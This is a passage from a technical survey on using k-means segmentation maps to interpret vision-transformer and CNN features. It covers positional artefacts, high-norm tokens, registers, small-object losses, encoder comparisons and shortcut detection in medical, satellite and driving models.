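In a point-matching test, the share of points matched correctly, to within 10% of the object's size, rose from 45.0% to 50.0% for DINOv3-Base and from 50.6% to 52.0% for DINOv3-Large. The Large version gained less even though Yu and colleagues found a stronger positional effect in it, possibly because the test uses points on objects, while the false clusters lie along the edges of the frame. Removing more directions helped at first, then made the results worse, presumably because the extra directions also contained content.

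The corrected features are most useful for explanation when compared with the original ones. One can cluster both sets and see which borders disappear. A good test case would be the portrait used by Boubekki and colleagues, where the flowers split into an upper and a lower group. If the split vanished after correction, position would be the likely cause, but if it remained, the flowers' surroundings would be a better explanation.

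Pawlowsky and colleagues tried to remove position from the encoder. Setting DINOv2's four most positional channels to zero lowered the probe's $R^2$ only from 0.86 to 0.84, so other channels also encode position. They then replaced DINOv2's position vectors with ALiBi and retrained the network to reproduce its old features. The probe's $R^2$ fell to −0.06, and k-means no longer divided pictures of uniform steel into a centre and a rim. With a linear classifier, segmentation of ordinary photographs was about as good as before. But the new encoder needs more memory and handles large objects less well, because it tends to group their patches by local colour and texture. Its weights have also changed, so its maps don't explain DINOv2.

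### High-norm tokens and registers

Some maps have isolated patches of the wrong colour on a plain wall or sky. A common cause is a high-norm token, a patch token whose vector is far longer than those around it. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises the original findings by Darcet and colleagues that all of DINO's tokens have lengths below 100, while some of DINOv2's exceed 150. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that about 2% of DINOv2's patches have high-norm tokens.

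High-norm tokens mostly appear where a patch resembles its neighbours, and they hold information about the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues trained linear classifiers to classify ImageNet photographs from a single DINOv2 token. Accuracy was 84.5% with a high-norm token, 73.3% with an ordinary token from the centre of the image, and 85.6% with the class token, which is meant to summarise the image.

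Plain k-means is very sensitive to high-norm tokens. A vector of length 150 is at least 100 away from any vector of length 50, while two vectors of length 50 are at most 100 apart. A few high-norm tokens can therefore take up a whole cluster. Scaling vectors to the same length, or using cosine similarity, prevents this but doesn't restore the missing information about the patch, because the direction of a high-norm token reflects the whole image more than the patch.

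Registers are the usual remedy. They are extra tokens, added during training, where the network can store information about the whole image without overwriting patches. Jiang and colleagues found a way to add one to a finished network:

1. Run the encoder on many images and find the patches with very long vectors.
2. Look for neurons in the earlier layers that are consistently very active at those patches. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer stood out.
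3. Add an empty token to the input.
4. While the network runs, copy each of these neurons' highest activation to the new token and set its activation to zero everywhere else.

The long vectors then appear in the added token instead of the image. Simply switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the network depends on the information these tokens hold.

CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone has written another object's name on it. Jiang and colleagues used the same method to move the high-norm tokens onto the writing, which reduced the success rate of this attack from 50.5% to 7.5%. Blanking out the writing in the photograph had almost the same effect (7.6%). So the encoder loses much of a patch's own content when the patch becomes a high-norm token, and an odd colour there on the map correctly reflects that loss.

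Boubekki and colleagues mapped four photographs with the Small and Base versions of DINOv2, each with and without registers. The artefacts mainly affected the background and left the main objects, such as flower heads, intact. The artefacts either formed their own cluster or joined a meaningful one, and registers did not remove them entirely.

They support this with their object localisation test. Adding registers changed the Small version's scores by less than a point and raised the Base version's by 1.4 to 2.8 points. The test picks whichever segment fits the object best, so it is a fair check on whether the maps still capture objects, but it misses almost all errors in the background. On COCO-Stuff, where background materials cover more than two thirds of the pixels, such errors could still make much of a map wrong.

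Jiang and colleagues saw a much larger effect with LOST, a method that has to find the object by itself. With DINOv2-Large, it located an object in 32.2% of the VOC 2007 photographs without registers, 53.8% with their added register and 56.2% with trained registers. Stray background tokens can cause a method like this to pick the wrong region. Cleaner tokens don't always help, though, since the added register made almost no difference for OpenCLIP (30.8% and 30.9%).

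One can check a map for these artefacts by plotting the length of every token next to it. The lengths should be measured before the final layer normalisation, which removes most of the differences between them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) treats the longest 2% of tokens in each encoder as abnormal. This makes encoders comparable, but a fixed percentage would flag tokens even in a network with no artefacts. A histogram of the lengths is more informative because true outliers form a separate group.

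### Block patterns

The tokens of DINOv2 and CLIP also produce rectangular blocks that don't follow the outlines of objects. Yu and colleagues saw these blocks in their maps and cite earlier work that attributed them to the position vectors. According to Pawlowsky and colleagues, that work found that the pattern hardly depended on the photograph and resembled the network's features for an empty input.

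If a block appears in the same place when the encoder receives a blank image, position is the likely cause. If it moves from photograph to photograph and coincides with unusually long vectors, it is more likely a high-norm token. In both cases, k-means reveals an artefact that the encoder produced.

The same earlier work trained a separate network to clean the features. Pawlowsky and colleagues tested it on DINOv2 and found that it reduced differences between left and right but emphasised those between top and bottom. The overall $R^2$ of the position probe fell only from 0.86 to 0.80. The cleaning network also learns its own transformation, so a map of its output no longer shows DINOv2's features alone.

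### Small and distant objects

In a full-size Cityscapes frame, which is 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high, a pedestrian might be 60 pixels wide. Shrinking the frame to a height of 224 pixels makes the pedestrian 13 pixels wide, so an encoder with 16-pixel patches has no patch that contains only the pedestrian.

At best, all 10 pixel columns of the pedestrian fall inside one column of patches and fill 62.5% of its width. This happens for 7 of the 16 possible horizontal alignments with the grid. For the other 9, the pedestrian straddles a border between patches, and in the worst case it covers 5 pixel columns on each side, or 31% of a patch's width. An object has to be at least 31 pixels wide and 31 pixels high before it is certain to fill a whole patch.

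Suppose that pure pedestrian has the vector (0, 1), pure road has (1, 0), and a mixed patch has the average of the two, weighted by area. (A real encoder doesn't mix content so neatly.)

| Alignment | Patch vector | Cosine with road | Cosine with pedestrian | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one patch | (0.375, 0.625) | 0.51 | 0.86 | Pedestrian |
| Split evenly over two | (0.69, 0.31) | 0.91 | 0.41 | Road |

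The same person is visible on the map in one position and disappears after moving a few pixels sideways. Enlarging the features by interpolation cannot restore the person, because every interpolated vector is a weighted average of patch vectors, so its pedestrian entry cannot exceed the highest one among those patches. In the second position, the points between the two patches also have the vector (0.69, 0.31) and are labeled as road.

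A researcher can check for this by shifting the photograph by 8 pixels and mapping it again. If an object appears in only one of the two maps, it is missing from the other because of where the grid fell. Whether this counts as a failure of the encoder depends on the question, since the encoder computed only mixed vectors for this input, but the researcher chose how far to shrink the photograph. The vectors may also contain information about the pedestrian that is too weak to change the nearest centroid, so the pedestrian's absence from the map doesn't show that the encoder failed to represent the person.

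SegDiscover loses small objects earlier in the process. Huang and colleagues show COCO-Stuff photographs on which it performs poorly, and they name distant objects and objects with vague boundaries as the problems. They don't explain these failures or count them. For distant objects, a likely cause is the minimum superpixel size, 1,953 pixels in a 640 by 480 photograph. A distant cow that covers 500 pixels has to share a superpixel with the field. This fault comes from how the map is made, and inspecting the superpixels before encoding them would reveal it.

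Human labels are not always reliable for distant parts of a scene. In one photograph, a version of SegDiscover classed a distant view as "plants", while the annotators had labeled it as something else. Huang and colleagues consider both answers defensible.

### Vague boundaries

Where a hill fades into mist, neighbouring pixels differ little in colour, so a superpixel algorithm that joins similar neighbours may merge the hill and the sky into one segment. The encoder then receives both as a single piece and cannot separate them, however different their features would have been.

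Clustering the features of the whole photograph avoids this problem but can add boundaries that aren't in the encoder's features. If the features change gradually from hill to sky, k-means still draws a sharp line somewhere between the two, and a different random start may put the line somewhere else.

Besides repeating the clustering, one can measure each pixel's margin, the difference between its similarity to the nearest centroid and to the second nearest. Drawing pixels with a small margin in a paler shade would show the border as a band. A narrow band is normal at a sharp edge, because interpolation produces intermediate vectors there, but a band many patches wide is a sign that the features themselves change gradually.

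### When common content takes most of the clusters

SegDiscover splits the roads and buildings in Cityscapes into several clusters each, which leaves fewer clusters for everything else. K-means favours such splits because common content makes up more of the sum it minimises.

A simplified case shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the road has $N$ vectors spread evenly along a line of length $L$ in latent space. Giving the road a second centroid lowers the sum of squared distances by

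$$N\left(\frac{L^2}{12} - \frac{L^2}{48}\right) = \frac{NL^2}{16}.$$

Suppose also that $n$ vectors of traffic signs lie close together at a distance $d$ from the centroid of a much larger group, which has absorbed them. A centroid of their own would lower the sum by about $nd^2$. If only one centroid is available, the signs get it when

$$d > \frac{L}{4}\sqrt{\frac{N}{n}}.$$

If the road makes up 40% of the vectors and the signs 0.5%, the square root of the ratio is about 8.9. The signs must then be more than 2.2 times as far from the centroid of the larger group as one end of the road is from the other. An encoder could separate signs from everything else and still fail this condition, and the map would then misrepresent what the encoder has learned.

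The classes that SegDiscover missed on COCO-Stuff fit this pattern. Five of the nine classes without a cluster were electronics, appliances, food, kitchenware and accessories, which are mostly small objects. With SwAV, another self-supervised encoder, electronics and food did get clusters, so the number of pixels cannot be the only cause. Huang and colleagues also warn that their method may miss concepts that are rare in the dataset.

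Reclustering the members of a single large cluster can show whether it has absorbed rare content. If traffic signs, for example, then form their own group, the encoder had separated them and the first clustering had too few centroids. Another option is to start with many clusters, draw the same number of vectors from each, and run k-means again on this balanced sample. This gives rare content more influence, but it does the same for artefacts and mixed patches, which may end up with their own centroids.

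### Pixels that fit no cluster

Every patch is assigned to its nearest centroid, even if it isn't close to any of them. Suppose a patch of sky has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with its nearest centroid and 0.41 with the next, while a patch of an unusual sculpture has 0.34 and 0.33. Both get a solid colour, and the map doesn't show that the second assignment was almost arbitrary. SegDiscover (Huang et al.) acknowledges that its method has the same limitation.

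The procedure forces this assignment even if the encoder's vector for the sculpture is quite distinctive. One remedy is to add an "unassigned" class for pixels whose highest similarity, or whose margin, is below a threshold. The threshold is hard to set because typical similarities differ between encoders. If all of an encoder's vectors share a large constant part, even unrelated patches have a cosine similarity near 1. One could set a separate threshold for each encoder, for instance so that the same share of pixels is unassigned in all of them, but this would hide any real difference in how well the clusters fit.

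Some algorithms have a built-in class for unassigned points. DBSCAN, for example, forms clusters where points are dense and treats isolated points as noise. *INSID3* rejects DBSCAN because density becomes unreliable in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Density-based methods therefore usually have to reduce the number of dimensions first, which can discard the distinctions the map is supposed to show.

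An unassigned area may still be meaningful. If similar sculptures appear in fifty photographs, for example, their vectors may form a tight group that was too small to get a centroid. It is worth clustering the unassigned vectors separately before dismissing them.

### Touching objects of one kind

A semantic map correctly merges a row of parked cars into one region, but this can suggest that the encoder doesn't distinguish the individual cars. A map with 27 clusters for a whole collection can't show whether the encoder does. Its centroids represent what cars in thousands of photographs have in common, so they don't capture differences between two cars in the same street.

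There is evidence that encoders do make such distinctions. Using frozen DINOv3 features and one marked example, *INSID3* reached an mIoU of 67.0% on PerMIS, a dataset in which the task is to find one particular object, such as the user's own dog, among others that look similar. The features must therefore contain a good deal of information about individual objects, at least when their appearance differs; identical cars would be harder to tell apart.

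When a map merges several cars into one region, one can check whether patches within one car are more similar to each other than to patches in neighbouring cars. Clustering only the patches in that region may also separate the cars. But neighbouring cars also differ in position, so the split could be another positional effect. Repeating the test with position removed from the features would help rule this out.

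### The cost of finer maps

More clusters give rare content a better chance of its own colour, but they also break up objects. *INSID3* measured this with agglomerative clustering, which starts with every patch as its own group and keeps merging similar groups until none are similar enough. The similarity required for a merge sets the level of detail. In one experiment, the method had to answer with a single cluster:

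| Required similarity | Whole objects (COCO), mIoU | Object parts (PASCAL-Part), mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (coarser) | 50.6 | 31.1 |
| 0.6 (finer) | 42.8 | 36.2 |

Finer clusters were better for parts and worse for whole objects, so no single setting suits both. A hierarchy avoids the choice by keeping every level, from parts to objects to larger regions. But 20 million patch vectors form about 200 trillion pairs to compare, so researchers usually build a separate hierarchy for each photograph, and the colours are then no longer shared between photographs.

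A compromise is to run k-means on the whole collection with 1,000 clusters and then merge the centroids step by step into a hierarchy, which requires comparing fewer than 500,000 pairs. The colours stay comparable across photographs at every level of the hierarchy. However, merging can't separate anything that the 1,000 clusters have already mixed, and a reader has to look at several maps instead of one.

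Higher resolution is the most direct remedy for small objects. At full size, the Cityscapes pedestrian is 60 pixels wide and always spans at least two whole columns of patches. But a full-size frame has 8,192 patches, compared with 392 at a height of 224 pixels, so self-attention makes about 437 times as many comparisons. A larger input can also change the features, but when Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged a photograph of a dog from 518 to 1,246 pixels, DINOv2 and DINOv3 still gave similar features to the patches of its head.

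Cutting the frame into tiles and encoding each one separately takes much less computation, but each tile lacks the context of the others. An encoder with a strong positional effect also treats every tile as a complete frame. With DINOv3-Large, false "ceiling" and "floor" strips could appear along the edges of every tile, including tiles from the middle of the street.

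## Using the maps to compare encoders and find faults in training

Researchers can see how differently two encoders group a scene by mapping the same photographs with both. But the maps also depend on the images used for clustering, the number of clusters, the encoder layer, and the rule for matching clusters to classes. A comparison is fair only if these are the same for both encoders or follow the same stated rule.

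### Running a fair comparison

Yu and colleagues vary one factor at a time. To compare training methods, they fix the architecture, the type of vector and the rule for choosing the layer. To compare sizes, they fix the training method instead.

The training images are harder to hold constant. MAE, MoCo v3, iBOT and DINO were all trained on ImageNet-1K, but DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion, and OpenCLIP on about two billion image-text pairs. The training task is a plausible cause of differences between MAE's and DINO's maps, but differences between MAE's and DINOv2's could just as well come from the amount of data.

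In *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, Paulke, Hansen and colleagues avoided this problem by training three encoders of the same design on the same Cityscapes photographs. One learned to remove noise from images, one (Barlow Twins) to compute matching features for altered copies of an image, and one to predict where in the frame a patch came from. For every image and each of five classes, such as car or road, they used human labels to find a vector in latent space that picks out the class. They then clustered these vectors and checked whether the clusters matched the classes.

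| Encoder | Agreement of clusters with classes (1 is perfect) | mIoU with a trained segmentation network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise removal | 1.00 | 45.73 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.74 | 42.14 |
| Patch position | 0.64 | 34.85 |
| Untrained | 0.47 | not given |

Both measures rank the trained encoders in the same order, though three encoders are too few to show that one measure predicts the other. The method also got the location of each class from the labels, so k-means on the plain features might not find the same groups.

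Differences in the patch grid can also make a comparison unfair. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026), an audit of frozen encoders for medical segmentation, uses grids ranging from 7 × 7 patches for one version of CLIP to 16 × 16 for DINOv2. A lesion that covers 1% of the image has the area of about half a patch on the coarse grid and two and a half patches on the fine one, so the coarse map could miss it even if both encoders had learned the same amount. The audit also takes CLIP's tokens before the final layer normalisation and DINOv2's after it. It lists which features it takes from each encoder, so readers can at least allow for these differences.

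Using the same number of clusters for every encoder is necessary, but a single number can still mislead. Boubekki and colleagues ran their object localisation test on three small transformers with three settings:

| Photographs | Clusters | Supervised | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | 3 | 62.0 | 58.6 | 63.2 |
| VOC07 | 5 | 68.7 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| VOC07 | 7 | 66.0 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| COCO | 3 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 54.7 |
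| COCO | 5 | 64.1 | 60.6 | 65.1 |
| COCO | 7 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 66.9 |

DINO comes last in every row. Either the supervised encoder or DINOv2 comes first, depending on the photographs and, on VOC07, the number of clusters. DINO's last place holds only for this test. Engstler, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues found in *Understanding Self-Supervised Features for Learning Unsupervised Instance Segmentation* that DINO's features describe content very well but are worse than MAE's at separating individual objects.

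### Best layer or last layer

The highest mIoU usually comes from a middle layer, so most encoders score lower at the last layer, but the size of the drop varies widely. In the point-matching test of Yu and colleagues, most self-supervised encoders declined only mildly after their best layer, and both sizes of iBOT did best at the last layer. The supervised transformer and OpenCLIP declined much more. By the last layer, their features for a point on an object often resembled those of irrelevant background in the other photograph, while DINOv3 still picked out the right part.

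A last-layer comparison thus favours iBOT over the supervised transformer. Their outputs do differ, but the supervised transformer may still have computed local detail in an earlier layer.

Even "last layer" is not precise enough as a rule, because two researchers could follow it and disagree about which model size is better. For the supervised transformer's last-layer tokens, the Large version had a higher mIoU than the Base version before the final layer normalisation (9.95 against 9.09) but a lower one after it (11.70 against 12.16).

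Some differences between encoders are visible only in the middle layers. *Growing to See* (2026) compares ordinary training with "growing", in which a network starts with few layers and gains more during training. The researchers trained a separate prediction head on each layer of MAE and DINOv3 networks. The grown networks performed much better in the middle layers, but their lead often shrank towards the last layer. A grown MAE came close to its final accuracy in classification and segmentation by layers 16 to 18, whereas the ordinary one improved mainly in later layers. If clustering follows the same pattern, the two networks' maps would look much more alike at the last layer than in the middle layers.

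The best-layer rule favours larger encoders, because the highest of a Large encoder's 24 layer scores is more likely to be inflated by chance than the highest of a Base encoder's 12. One remedy is to choose the layer on one set of labelled images and compute the score on another. Plotting the score for every layer, as Yu and colleagues also do, makes the choice less important. *DDxBasis* (2026), a method for explaining medical classifiers built on frozen encoders, avoids the choice by using patch tokens from all layers.

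The layer with the highest mIoU may not be the easiest to interpret. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people examined 200 sparse-autoencoder features per layer in three transformers. Features in early and late layers were generally easier to understand than those in middle layers, which included features for vanishing points and for the narrow space between two objects. These were single features, not clusters, but clusters in middle layers may be similarly hard to name.

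### Four encoders in SegDiscover

Huang and colleagues ran SegDiscover on COCO-Stuff with four ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet, one with labels and three (MoCo, SwAV and DeepCluster-V2) without. They also listed which of the 27 classes had at least one cluster named after them.

| Encoder | mIoU | Pixel accuracy | Classes with a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 10.12 | 50.23 | at least 19 |
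| MoCo | 13.38 | 54.62 | 19 |
| SwAV | 13.62 | 54.65 | 21 |
| DeepCluster-V2 | 14.34 | 56.53 | 18 |

DeepCluster-V2 has the best mIoU but the fewest classes. Huang and colleagues single out the supervised encoder and SwAV as doing well on the number of classes. The supervised encoder has the worst mIoU, but it is the only one with a cluster for "floor". No encoder has a cluster for ceilings, appliances, kitchenware or accessories.

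The rankings differ because a class counts as discovered if it is the most common label in even one cluster, however mixed that cluster is. A class without a cluster has an IoU of 0, so multiplying the mIoU by 27 and dividing by the number of discovered classes gives an estimate of how well the clusters fit those classes. The estimate is 21.5 for DeepCluster-V2, 19.0 for MoCo, 17.5 for SwAV and at most 14.4 for the supervised encoder, whose clusters reached many classes but fitted them poorly.

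In the example maps, the supervised encoder tends to locate objects poorly, and its segments often include some of an object's surroundings. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the labels, arguing that when a network learns to classify whole images, the training signal reaches an object's context as well as the object. For instance, if most photographs labelled "boat" also contain water, the water helps to predict the label, and training may make the features of boat and water more alike.

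This is plausible, but the maps are weak evidence for it because SegDiscover retrained each encoder before producing them. The original encoders received only cropped superpixels with the surroundings blanked out, so retraining could have caused any spread from an object into its context in these maps. A more direct test would cluster the four frozen encoders' features of whole photographs, then count how many pixels just outside each labelled object share the object's cluster.

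The result may also be specific to these networks. In Boubekki and colleagues' localisation test, the supervised transformer beat DINO in every setting. That test uses a different architecture and score, so the two results don't contradict each other, but together they show that supervised training doesn't always produce worse maps.

### Larger encoders and clusters of body parts

The Large encoders that Yu and colleagues tested often had a lower mIoU than their Base versions, although they were better at matching points. One possible reason is that some Large encoders group image regions by body part. Clusters of body parts appeared in these encoders with 97 clusters, and even with 27, iBOT-Large grouped heads, arms and legs across humans and animals more consistently than iBOT-Base did.

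The merged COCO-Stuff labels have one class for people and another for all animals, so a cluster of heads from both is partly wrong whichever class it gets. Suppose a collection contains equally many patches of human heads, human bodies, animal heads and animal bodies, with these vectors:

| | Head | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Human | $(a, 0, b, 0)$ | $(a, 0, 0, b)$ |
| Animal | $(0, a, b, 0)$ | $(0, a, 0, b)$ |

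Here $a$ is the strength of the difference between humans and animals, and $b$ is the strength of the difference between heads and bodies. The squared distance between a human head and an animal head is $2a^2$, and between a human head and a human body it is $2b^2$. With two clusters, k-means therefore separates humans from animals if $a > b$, and heads from bodies if $b > a$. The human–animal map has an mIoU of 100%. In the head–body map, each cluster is half human and half animal, so each class has an IoU of 1/3 and the mIoU is 33%.

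The features are no worse in the second case, since the encoder still distinguishes humans from animals. Four clusters would separate all four groups, and majority matching would give an mIoU of 100% for either encoder. One-to-one matching would give only 50%, because it would match each class to only one of its two clusters.

The same change in the features improves keypoint matching. If the marked point is a horse's ear, the other photograph also shows a horse, so $a$ makes no difference. A wrong part is $2b^2$ away from the marked point, so a larger $b$ makes mistakes less likely. If $b$ grows with the encoder's size, matching can therefore improve while mIoU falls.

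This agrees with the measured results. Between the Base and Large models, the share of points that the tokens matched correctly rose from 31.0% to 38.8% for the supervised transformer, from 43.5% to 49.0% for iBOT and from 57.9% to 60.3% for DINOv3.

The lower mIoU may have causes other than finer features. The Large DINOv2 with registers also produced many small, fragmented segments, which Yu and colleagues link to less consistent features among neighbouring patches, and the positional effect may lower DINOv3-Large's score. The evidence for part-level clusters consists of example images. Yu and colleagues ran five encoders with 97 clusters but show only iBOT and DINOv2 with registers, where the findings were most striking. Scoring both encoder sizes against body-part labels would be a stronger test. If the larger encoder scored lower for whole objects but higher for parts, finer features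 would be the likely explanation. If it scored lower for both, noise or position would be more likely.

### A black box on chest X-rays

Boubekki and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut, a misleading cue, to see how it would affect an encoder's maps. They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a single hospital. For half of the networks, they added a small black box at a random place in every image without pneumonia. These networks could then do well by detecting the box and ignoring the lungs.

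They trained four networks, with and without boxes and with and without augmentation (random changes to the training images). They then used 200 images to group features from the last two blocks into ten clusters, and mapped two negative X-rays with and without a box.

| Training images | Augmentation | Effect of adding a box to the test image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | First map unchanged, second map changed |
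| Original | Yes | First map unchanged, second map changed more |
| Boxes on negatives | No | One cluster spreads far beyond the box |
| Boxes on negatives | Yes | One cluster spreads far beyond the box |

Among the networks trained on the original images, the one trained with augmentation also produced more detailed maps of images without a box, splitting each lung into an upper and a lower region. Augmentation did not prevent the shortcut, which is unsurprising because a black box usually remains visible after an image is flipped or shifted.

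A saliency map of the "no pneumonia" score would probably highlight the box, and it would be the better tool for finding what drives the prediction. The segmentation map also shows how the encoder represents the rest of the image. In the networks trained with boxes, the lungs still had their own clusters and looked much as before, except near the box. This suggests that the encoder kept the features that distinguish the lungs, so retraining only the classification head on clean images might repair the classifier. Boubekki and colleagues did not try this. They also didn't test whether adding a box to an X-ray with pneumonia changes the prediction to negative. That test would show directly that the network relies on the box.

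The spread of the cluster needs careful interpretation because each deep feature vector in a convolutional network depends on a wide neighbourhood, so a box can alter the features around it even if the network learned nothing about boxes. The networks trained on the original images are a useful control for this, and one of their two maps did change. The choice of images for the clustering could also matter. The paper doesn't say where the 200 images came from. If they came from each network's own training set, boxes were common in the clustering images for two of the networks and absent for the other two, so only the first two could have formed a cluster for boxes. Fitting the clusters for all four networks on the same mixture of images, with and without boxes, would remove this doubt.

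With only two X-rays and one network per training regime, the experiment is a demonstration more than a measurement. To measure the spread, one could add a box to several hundred X-rays and compute

$$S = \frac{\text{number of grid cells whose cluster changes}}{\text{number of grid cells that the box touches}}.$$

If a box touches 4 cells and 40 cells change, $S$ is 10. Comparing the average $S$ of the four networks, over several training runs of each, would show how much of the spread comes from learning the shortcut.

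Boubekki and colleagues knew where to look, but in practice nobody knows the shortcut in advance. One way to search for it is to compare how much of the image each cluster covers in positive and negative cases. A cluster that appears in nearly all negative X-rays and almost no positive ones may be a shortcut, but it could also be a real sign of healthy lungs, so someone has to inspect its members.

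### Faults in medical, satellite and driving encoders

Encoders for tissue slides have a fault that resembles the black box. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) plotted the feature vectors of ten such encoders in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. For most of the encoders, the vectors grouped more clearly by medical centre than by biological class. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) shows the same grouping in breast cancer images with the encoder UNI, and reports that features often retain information about the hospital even after correction for staining differences. A classifier trained on such features could learn that one hospital has more cancer cases and use the hospital as a shortcut.

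These plots have one point for each piece of a slide, so they don't show which tissue within a piece the encoder represents differently, but a segmentation map could. One would cluster patch tokens from several hospitals together and compute the normalised mutual information between cluster and hospital, as for position in the frame. Hospitals also treat different patients, so the comparison needs human labels as a baseline. Pairs of images that show the same tissue under different scanners or stains would give a cleaner comparison, because any change in a patch's cluster would have a technical cause. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses such matched images to improve encoders after their main training.

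Evidence from chest X-rays suggests that patch-level maps could reveal things that an image-level check misses. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) inserted small artificial changes into X-rays and trained linear classifiers to detect them from the features of five encoders. With the class token, detection was close to guessing for many of the changes (an AUC of 0.50 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). With only the patch tokens at the changed spot, the AUC was at least 0.99 in all of those cases. The encoders had computed the information, but it didn't reach the vector for the whole image. However, *CANDOR* (2026) points out that the patch-level test needs an annotated region. K-means runs without annotations, and a lesion of a few patches could easily fail to get its own cluster.

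Satellite researchers already use label-free maps to compare encoders. *A Complex-valued SAR Foundation Model Based on Physically Inspired Representation Learning* (2025) segments radar images without labels, using features from its own encoder and two others. It shows the maps next to those from the Yamaguchi algorithm, an older method without a neural network, which serves as a control much as superpixels do for photographs.

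*Towards Scalable Foundation Model for Multi-modal and Hyperspectral Geospatial Data* (2025) uses principal components to colour the patch features of an encoder that takes both optical and radar images. The combined features looked mostly like the optical ones, which the researchers expected because the optical images have more channels. Clustering the features could measure this imbalance, for example by computing the adjusted Rand index between the combined map and each single-sensor map. If changing the radar input barely changed the combined map, the encoder would be gaining little from radar.

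Finding a fault can also lead to a repair. *Lens* (2026), a search system for satellite images, uses the correction from *INSID3* to remove the positional part of DINOv3's features before storing them. Otherwise, a search for a harbour in the corner of one tile could return whatever lies in the same corner of other tiles.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) looked for groups in a driving network's features without drawing maps. It grouped sparse-autoencoder features that tend to be active in the same scenes. The four main groups corresponded to turning left, turning right, heading straight while slow or stationary, and heading straight at speed, although the grouping used neither the route nor the speed. Such groups describe whole scenes, so they can't show whether the network separates a cyclist from a parked car. A segmentation map could show that, but it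 wouldn't show the difference between fast and slow driving if the same road and cars appeared in both.

Anyone using these features to warn of failures should compare them with simpler signals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested failure monitors for two driving systems, one that draws lane maps and one that plans the car's path. Internal features predicted failures well in both. But for the lane-mapping system, a monitor that used only the predicted lanes did better, and adding internal features to it brought no statistically clear improvement. A warning based on segmentation maps would likewise have to catch failures that the system's ordinary outputs don't already reveal.
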